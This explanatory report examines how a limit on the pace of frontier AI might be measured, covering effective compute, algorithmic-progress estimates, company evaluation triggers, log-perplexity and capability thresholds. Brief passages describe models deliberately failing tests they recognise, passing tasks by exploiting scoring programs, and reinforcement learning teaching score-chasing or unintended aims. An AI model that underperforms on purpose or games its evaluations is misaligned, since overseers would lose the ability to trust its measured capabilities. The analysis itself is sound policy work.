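The companies welcomed the statement, which did not commit them to anything. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that "at some point in the future" progress might be so fast that the world would need to pace it. Three years earlier, OpenAI had used almost the same words about limiting the growth of compute. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the US government. By November, both Amodei and Pachocki had proposed specific limits.

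## Can effective compute measure the step from one model to the next?

Training compute is a simple measure of the step between two models, but it doesn't account for better methods, so a developer could stay under a compute cap and still build a much stronger model. Effective compute is the usual way to correct for this. It measures the step only roughly, with errors of a factor of two or more, and works best for pretraining.

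### The definition

Effective compute multiplies the operations a developer spends by how efficiently its methods use them:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

The efficiency factor compares a new method with an older one. Researchers choose a level of performance, such as a benchmark score or a loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token), and work out how much compute each method needs to reach it:

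algorithmic efficiency = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

Suppose a developer's last evaluated model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its next model takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reaches a loss that would have required 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old method. Training compute has doubled and efficiency has tripled, so effective compute has grown sixfold, or by 0.78 orders of magnitude (0.30 + 0.48). A rule that capped the increase between models at fourfold would allow the new model if it counted training compute, but prohibit it if it counted effective compute.

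Because gains in compute and efficiency multiply, a faster pace has a larger effect than people may expect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a year in which compute and efficiency each triple, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup rather than an 18-fold one.

An earlier version of the same document, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), defines a model as having K times the effective compute of a baseline if it performs as well as the baseline would have with K times the training compute. An auditor can apply this definition without knowing which new methods the developer used, but needs to know how much better the model performs and how much more training compute the baseline would have needed to match it without new methods. This amount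 of compute is hard to establish.

### Estimating the efficiency factor

The most direct approach is to reproduce an old result with new methods and compare the compute used. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet, the best system of 2012, took 44 times less compute than training AlexNet originally did.

This is much harder at the frontier. To confirm a threefold efficiency gain at full size, a developer would have to train a model with the old method, using three times the new model's compute. That control run would cost more than the new model and produce a second model just as strong, which a cap is supposed to prevent. In practice, researchers train small models and extrapolate, or fit statistical trends to existing models.

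Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the statistical route. They collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D. To account for better methods, the researchers let N and D each count for more every year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they were. The growth rate of these "effective" quantities gives the rate of algorithmic progress.

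"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.8-fold a year, a figure usually rounded to three, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate covers only pretraining and its data end in 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

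A single yearly rate also hides how uneven progress is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change. Language models moved from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which they still use today. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between model size and training data. An auditor who assumed a steady threefold gain every year would overstate the gain in most steps and badly understate it in a few.

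The gains also depend on the size of the model. In very small models, at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations tested together gave only about an eightfold improvement over the LSTM. The improvement was far greater at larger scales. A developer that tests a new method on small models could therefore underestimate its effect in a large one.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

Later estimates are higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, a method that Epoch AI also uses for its Capabilities Index. They then related the score to training compute:

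score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model's score rises when the developer adds compute and changes nothing else, and b represents the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers needed groups of models that differed only in compute. They found enough data for just three groups, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each, and k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

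The three LLaMA groups imply very different gains, of four times a year for LLaMA 2, five for the original LLaMA and 20 for LLaMA 3.1. With the uncertainty within each group included, the range is one to 50. If k is low, extra compute explains little of the improvement in scores, and the formula attributes the rest to better methods. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to discard it. When they used the models with the best methods at each date instead of those with the highest scores, the central estimate rose to nine times a year.

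The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a late-2025 analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI. It measures how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. The author took scores from an index of ten benchmarks and tracked how the least training compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights was almost 60-fold. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent confidence interval of two to 200.

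Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. For a cap on the leading developers, the more relevant figure is how much improved methods contribute to their own next model. The catch-up rate matters more for deciding which trailing companies a rule should cover, since a fixed compute threshold would miss more of them every year.

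Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the 2025 benchmark paper, disputed the method in comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were producing the result. The author removed them and got a median of 16 again and a weighted average of 44, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that three times a year was too low for catch-up progress. As a test case, the author predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in the year after its release, and Shah predicted about 13-fold.

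Statistical estimates can also go wrong because developers choose how much compute to use. If companies with better methods also train larger models, the estimate attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and understates algorithmic progress. If they train smaller models, it overstates algorithmic progress. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suspects that most of the gains come from better training data rather than new algorithms.

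*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three commonly cited figures that do agree: the eight-month halving, Amodei's 2025 figure of about four times a year, and a threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling price of using AI models. Their agreement offers limited reassurance, because the first covers pretraining, the second is a guess and the third concerns the cost of running models.

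The table applies the main estimates to a new model that a developer trains one year after its last, with twice the compute.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain in a year | Resulting step |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining only | 3× (1.8 to 5.3×) | 6× (3.6 to 10.6×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 6× (1 to 50×) | 12× (2 to 100×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), best methods | 9× (3 to 40×) | 18× (6 to 80×) |
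| MIRI, catch-up | 20× (2 to 200×) | 40× (4 to 400×) |

### How far two auditors could disagree

An auditor with access to a developer's records could estimate the step directly, by testing the new model and looking at the developer's own experiments, instead of relying on industry averages. Two competent and honest auditors could still reach different estimates.

At their high settings, for example, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 score 2.28 and 2.51 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. The 2025 paper doesn't calculate the step between them, but under its formula the step is e raised to the difference in scores divided by k. The step is 3.2 times with the value of k from LLaMA 2, 6.8 times with the value from LLaMA 3.1, and 3.9 times with the average.

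Under a fourfold cap, one auditor would approve o3 and the other would reject it, although they agree on both scores and on the formula. Their estimates of the step differ by a factor of 2.1, or 0.33 OOM, which is more than the entire step that a 0.2 OOM cap would allow. This difference doesn't include any disagreement about whether the scores are accurate.

A developer could narrow the gap by training a series of its own models that differ only in compute and measuring k on them. There would then be no need to borrow a value from Meta's models, but the auditors would still have to extrapolate from small runs to the full-sized one.

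They would also have to agree on what to test. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of data relevant to dangerous abilities, such as coding and science. Suppose a new model is a sixfold step in coding and a twofold step in science. If the auditors weight the two equally on a logarithmic scale, the overall step is 3.5 times. If they give coding 80 per cent of the weight, it is 4.8. Anyone who could choose the weights after seeing these results could decide whether the model exceeded a fourfold limit.

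Multiplying efficiency gains across several years can overstate progress. If developers cut the compute needed to train a model for coding tenfold in one year, and for mathematics tenfold in the next, they have not cut it a hundredfold for either. Auditors would do better to measure each step against the last evaluated model than to multiply gains since a distant baseline.

### What the measure leaves out

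*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after pretraining, including giving models tools such as a web browser, better prompting, software that lets a model work through a task in stages, and picking the best of several answers. To compare these techniques, it converts each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute needed to get the same improvement.

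Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the benchmarks they improved, and some were worth more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically used less than one per cent of the original training compute. A developer could therefore pass an evaluation with a sixfold step, then add one such technique and have the equivalent of a 30-fold step on some tasks, with almost no change in recorded compute. These figures come from a review of published results, not new experiments, and a technique that helps with one task may do little for another.

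Auditors can include such gains if they measure effective compute by test scores. They would miss most of these gains if they used the loss on ordinary text instead. OpenAI's perplexity graph uses that loss, and it is almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

Reinforcement learning also makes the compute part of effective compute harder to count. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* generally leaves post-training compute out of its training figures. Its author believed that this was under ten per cent of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models studied, but mentioned Grok 4 as one that used a lot. An auditor could add reinforcement learning and pretraining operations together, but that would count them equally when an operation of each may improve a model by very different amounts.

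Effective compute leaves out the compute that a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models do better when they work longer on a problem, so the same model can have several levels of capability. On the index that MIRI used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 with reasoning and 41 without. Auditors who tested it without reasoning would record a smaller step than users could get by turning reasoning on. The MIRI author did not consider this a major concern, because running costs are small compared with what a determined attacker can spend. Shah thought running costs do matter for the harder tasks that people will pay for. For a safety limit, it makes sense to test at the highest setting available, since an attacker would use it.

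Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, poses a different problem because it lets a small model acquire some of what a large one learned at great expense. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis because the final training run doesn't include all the compute behind them. The MIRI author objects that outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled, and that in any case followers will keep learning from existing models.

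When a small model is distilled from a large one, an auditor who can see the records still has to decide how much of the large model's compute to count. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP and the small one 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ with all of the large model's compute included and 10²⁵ with none of it, an 11-fold difference that depends only on the accounting rule. Newer small models can also beat older large ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute. Under a cap on raw compute, the stronger model would count as a step down, whatever mixture of distillation and better methods produced it.

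### The 2×, 4× and 6× triggers

Between 2023 and 2024, three leading developers used effective compute to decide when to test their models again. OpenAI set the threshold at a twofold increase, Anthropic at fourfold and Google DeepMind at sixfold. None of these thresholds limited how much effective compute could grow.

If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI found it did up to May 2024, and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would reach a trigger set at a twofold increase in effective compute roughly every three months, a fourfold trigger every six months and a sixfold trigger every eight. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten all three intervals.

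OpenAI's rule was the strictest. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes the company's promise to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". A run that ended at eight times the effective compute of the last tested model would have needed tests at two, four and eight times.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower, not "critical". One sign of critical risk was that a model could find and confirm a twofold gain in compute efficiency on its own. Such a model could set off the twofold trigger without its developer buying more chips.

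OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company's summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes "scalable evaluations" and ways of checking that they measure the right things. A growth trigger matters less when a company can test its models frequently, as long as it does so.

Anthropic had trouble applying such numbers. In a review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. It had also promised tests with a safety margin covering a further sixfold scale-up, but in one domain it had not designed the tests to establish that margin. The company said its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

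From October 2024, Anthropic used the fourfold trigger alongside the six-month one. Under version 2.2, a model needed comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model tested that way. This meant it had either four times the effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. Otherwise, it needed no further tests. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because it had no metric for those improvements. It also called measuring effective compute an open research question and reserved the right to replace the measure.

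A critic quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic had committed only to checking "routinely" whether either limit had been passed, when it could have promised a full assessment at least every six months.

Two footnotes went beyond testing. Under one, if a model came out just below a dangerous threshold, the official in charge of the policy could choose to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. In the other, Anthropic promised to pause the training of any new model that reached the same effective compute as a model needing stronger security than the company could yet provide.

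The main text of version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has no fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already assessed, and any model in internal use within 30 days of determining that it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly", so the company decides how large a step counts.

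Effective scaling still appears in the footnote about ninefold and 81-fold years, which explains what Anthropic would regard as a doubling in the pace of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes detecting such a doubling with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which does not require an estimate of compute.

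## Should the limit be set on capability instead of compute?

Effective compute is an indirect estimate of what a model can do. A limit could instead apply to capability directly, by capping a model's score on some test or by naming capabilities that a developer may not build without safeguards. This would track the danger more closely than a limit on compute. But developers know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and they learn most of a model's capabilities only afterwards. Nobody has yet found a good scale for measuring capability, either.

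| Test | Limit on training compute | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers know the value before training? | Yes, from the number of chips and the planned running time | Partly: they can forecast average prediction error but not specific abilities |
| Does it track danger? | Loosely, and less well as methods improve | Better, if the tests cover the dangerous abilities |
| Can regulators compare companies? | Mostly, once they agree what to count | Only if companies take the same tests |
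| Can developers game it? | Yes, with better methods and more post-training | Yes, by making a model score badly |
| Does it stay usable as models improve? | The count does, but a fixed number goes out of date | Only while testers can keep writing harder tests |

### The case for compute

Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate a run's compute with simple arithmetic. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis of leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If each chip averaged 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 95 days of training comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. An engineer can do this calculation before the run begins, which matters because an increment cap is supposed to stop a developer from building too strong a model.

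But training compute is a weak guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is the stronger model. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many with far less. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed these models, some of which advanced the frontier.

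The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June uses compute only to decide which companies the rules cover. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants to review these criteria at least yearly and eventually replace the compute figure with a capability threshold, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

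Compute is a suitable filter for choosing which models to test further, because that filter can be rough. If regulators set the threshold too low, some harmless models go through extra tests. A cap on the wrong quantity does more damage, since it stops safe models or lets dangerous ones through.

### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki suggested that developers set shared limits using log-perplexity. It is the average, over all the tokens in a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

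log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, and so on. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is 0.84. If a better model raised the last probability from 0.2 to 0.25, the average would fall to 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to this average. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

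OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table combines the values in Pachocki's post for OpenAI with those that The Free Press Journal reports. The middle column converts each value into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

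| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further new abilities of an unknown kind |

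Pachocki prefers this measure to benchmarks because it stays useful for longer. Tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless for GPT-4, which scored near the maximum on them, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. He also expects AI systems to find a series of fundamental improvements to pretraining, perhaps as soon as 2027. Log-perplexity, unlike compute, would reflect such improvements, whether a person or a machine had found them.

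OpenAI's chief scientist proposes basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would have to reach a monitoring milestone before crossing a limit, and his example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also left open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

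Log-perplexity is more practical than most tests of ability because developers can forecast it from smaller training runs, check it repeatedly during pretraining, and stop if the model reaches the limit. They are less able to forecast what a model will be able to do at a given value. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for those that will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70. A developer could therefore know exactly when its model will enter that range without knowing whether that is safe.

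### Log-perplexity misses post-training

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different data, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

For a safety limit, the most serious of these is the omission of post-training, which the nearly flat curve from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 illustrates. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own curve and argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

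| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

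Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, so a limit on pretraining still caps how far post-training can go. Kaplan's figures don't refute this, because nobody has shown how much further reinforcement learning could have improved GPT-4o. But they show that the cap would be very loose, because scores at the same level of loss can differ by at least 22 points on the index.

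Log-perplexity and capability scores have moved together more closely in 2026. Anthropic's unreleased November model has a much lower log-perplexity than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI's log-perplexity has also fallen fast since GPT-5.3. Log-perplexity therefore looks like a poor summary of progress from 2023 to 2025 but a better one since. A regulator can't assume the next few years will resemble 2026, particularly if the limit gives developers a reason to shift their effort.

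Kaplan expects that if a rule restricted only pretraining, developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended aims. He points to automated misalignment ratings for four Anthropic models, where lower is better and the ratings fall as the amount of pretraining rises: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

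Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version in which developers would not train any model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down, and would include it in a wider set of rules. That seems right, because a perplexity limit covers the pretraining gains that a compute cap misses, but other rules have to cover post-training.

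### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves cannot show which company is ahead. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Microsoft's AI chief made a similar objection to PYMNTS.

Part of the problem is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is divided into. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file of code add up to 900. A model whose tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while a model that predicts the file equally well but divides it into 1,100 tokens has one of 0.82. On OpenAI's scale, that difference would move a model from roughly GPT-4's level most of the way to the level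 where transformative abilities appeared.

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges a separate problem, the small test sample. Either problem could produce the kind of artefact that Toby Ord suspects in the curve's shape, though Mowshowitz doubts that either did.

Evaluators could remove the tokenizer effect by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. The choice of test data is harder to fix. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on code and less well on medical literature, for example. An independent body could keep a secret test set covering many fields, but it would have to decide how much each field counts.

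An increment cap compares a company's new model with that company's last evaluated one, so an evaluator only has to keep the test data and method the same within each company. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the most useful information at first is how perplexity changes between models of the same family. Pachocki's common limit is more demanding because a single number has to mean the same thing at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

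### Gaming a capability limit

Developers usually game a benchmark by making a model look better than it is. A capability limit reverses the incentive, because a developer close to the limit gains from a bad score and can easily make a model do badly.

Larsen and colleagues write that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would give very low probabilities to tokens containing that letter, so it would get a poor log-perplexity on ordinary text. If one token in a hundred contained a "Z" and the model gave each of them a probability of one in a million, a true log-perplexity of 0.76 would appear as about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. A competent evaluator would notice this trick, but subtler gaps in the training data would be harder to spot. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety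 case (a structured argument that a model is safe), because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

Kaplan cites Goodhart's law as a more general warning: a measure becomes less reliable once people have to meet targets based on it.

Another weakness of benchmarks taken after post-training is that a model could deliberately fail them if it recognised that it was being tested. GPT-6 Astra recognised tests about half the time. Measuring compute avoids this problem, because a model's performance on tests doesn't change how much compute was used to train it.

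### Rankings without distances

Kaplan would put more weight on benchmarks that developers run after post-training, including capability indexes. These capture what log-perplexity misses, but an increment cap requires a measure of how far apart two models are, and benchmark scores mostly show which one is better.

The measured gap between two models depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose models A, B and C answer 60, 70 and 80 questions correctly out of 100. If the testers add 100 questions that B and C can answer and A cannot, the scores become 30, 85 and 90 per cent. The order is the same, but the gap between A and B has grown from 10 points to 55, and the gap between B and C has shrunk from 10 to 5. Under a cap of 20 points, a developer could have moved from A to B on the old test but not on the new one.

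The Epoch Capabilities Index handles some of this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the ability of each model. Its central equation is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model scores 50 per cent if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73 per cent if its capability is one unit higher, 88 if it is two units higher, and 95 if it is three. A gain from 50 to 73 per cent therefore counts as the same amount of progress on the index as a gain from 88 to 95.

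That equivalence comes from the curve Epoch AI chose. Other curves can fit the same scores about as well, and they would change the distances between models while leaving their order almost unchanged. A cap of, say, five index points a step would therefore look more precise than it is, and might allow a more dangerous step at 170 than at 130. The index is better for showing that progress has sped up sharply than for deciding whether a model close to a limit has exceeded it.

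METR's time horizon at least has a familiar unit. It is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. But measuring it requires tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026 METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A limit of 40 hours would be impossible to enforce until METR had written and timed a set of much longer tasks.

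Cheating makes the figure even less certain. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that take people about 16 hours. It completes eight honestly, passes five by exploiting the scoring program and fails seven. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the testers count cheating as failure, 65 per cent if they count it as success and 53 per cent if they leave those attempts out. The 50 per cent horizon is therefore below 16 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two, although the model's ability is the same. Counting cheating as failure seems the natural choice, but it would make a model that cheats often look weaker, and could keep the model below a capability limit because it cheats.

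Log-perplexity also makes it hard to set equal steps, because its minimum is unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the minimum even though each small gain means a larger leap in intelligence. If the minimum were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. A cap that allowed the same reduction every time would become more permissive as models approached the minimum. Regulators would have to shrink the permitted step each time without knowing by how much.

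The model with the lower loss is not even always the more accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models make a series of choices between two answers. One always gives the right answer a probability of 0.51, so it gets every choice right, with a loss of 0.67. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 nine times out of ten and 0.05 the other time, so it gets a tenth of the choices wrong, but its loss is only 0.35. This matters less when comparing two successive frontier models on a large body of text, where confidence and accuracy usually improve together.

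### Thresholds tied to safeguards

A capability threshold avoids the problem of measuring the distance between models, because evaluators only have to decide whether a model has reached it. It is also defined by the danger itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published safety policies, and METR's original 2024 review found capability thresholds in every policy it examined. A typical threshold is the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Developers promise stronger security and stricter controls on use for models that reach the threshold.

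A capability limit can take effect too late, because a developer can test for the ability only once the model exists. A compute cap can limit how far a developer overshoots the threshold, even if compute is a crude measure of the step between generations. The compute cap can therefore restrict how far a developer goes between tests, while capability thresholds determine when it must stop.

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposes moving the decision from companies to governments. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes his fifth principle for legislation, which would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of ability but doesn't meet the safety and security standards for that level. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* gives a similar account. The principle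 concerns what a model can do, in line with Anthropic's plan to move away from compute figures. His fourth principle is separate and would require a waiting period before a new model may help improve its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents all five principles as a minimum and wants states to remain free to go further.

This makes the choice of tests a political matter. Under current company policies, a developer that interprets a threshold generously faces mainly criticism. Under Amodei's plan, a judgement about a threshold could block a product worth billions, so the company would have a strong reason to contest it. Regulators would need tests that hold up when companies challenge them. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company's mid-July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, which suggests that such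 tests don't exist yet.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more ambitious proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which is close to Amodei's idea. They also proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with limits that change over time. Their reason is that people could lose control even of a system that shared their aims completely, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

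Under Amodei's principle, a company could build a model of any ability once its safeguards matched that ability. Altman and Brockman would sometimes refuse even then, because they think people should not hand control to something far more intelligent than themselves. Altman says the limits could loosen as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow. For now he expects monitoring and alignment to hold back progress, and OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

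OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it, with other evaluations, to set the thresholds. But a limit defined relative to human ability needs a human reference point, and a model's loss on a company's code doesn't provide one. AI is also far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so someone would have to decide which abilities count.

The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right that it would not stop any company today, since it contains no number or date. He is less fair to the principle on safeguards, which would restrict developers once they had agreed on a first threshold. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future,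 and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Outsiders cannot hold the company to that commitment until somebody defines the capability level at which it applies.

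## How much growth a year would the proposed limits allow?

Regulators can calculate the maximum yearly growth rate from the limit on the size of each step and the minimum interval between steps, then compare it with how fast AI has been growing. Other proposals set a yearly rate directly or put every company on the same schedule.

### From step and interval to a yearly rate

Suppose a new model may have at most k times the effective compute of the developer's last evaluated model, and at least T days must pass between steps. A year has room for 365/T steps, and each one multiplies the limit by k:

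maximum growth in a year = k^(365/T)

Anthropic's old evaluation trigger was fourfold growth or six months. If a law made those numbers the largest allowed step and the minimum interval, a developer could take two steps a year, for 16-fold growth (4 × 4). The table gives the yearly maximum for other combinations.

| Cap per step | 60 days between steps | 90 days | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
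| 1.6× (0.2 OOM) | 16× | 6.5× | 2.5× | 1.6× |
| 2× | 68× | 17× | 4× | 2× |
| 4× | 4,600× | 280× | 16× | 4× |
| 6× | 54,000× | 1,400× | 36× | 6× |

Effective compute has recently grown about 13-fold a year, if training compute grows four- to fivefold and methods improve threefold. A fourfold step every six months sounds strict, but it would allow slightly more than that. A limit slows growth only if the interval is long enough:

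T > 365 × ln k / ln g

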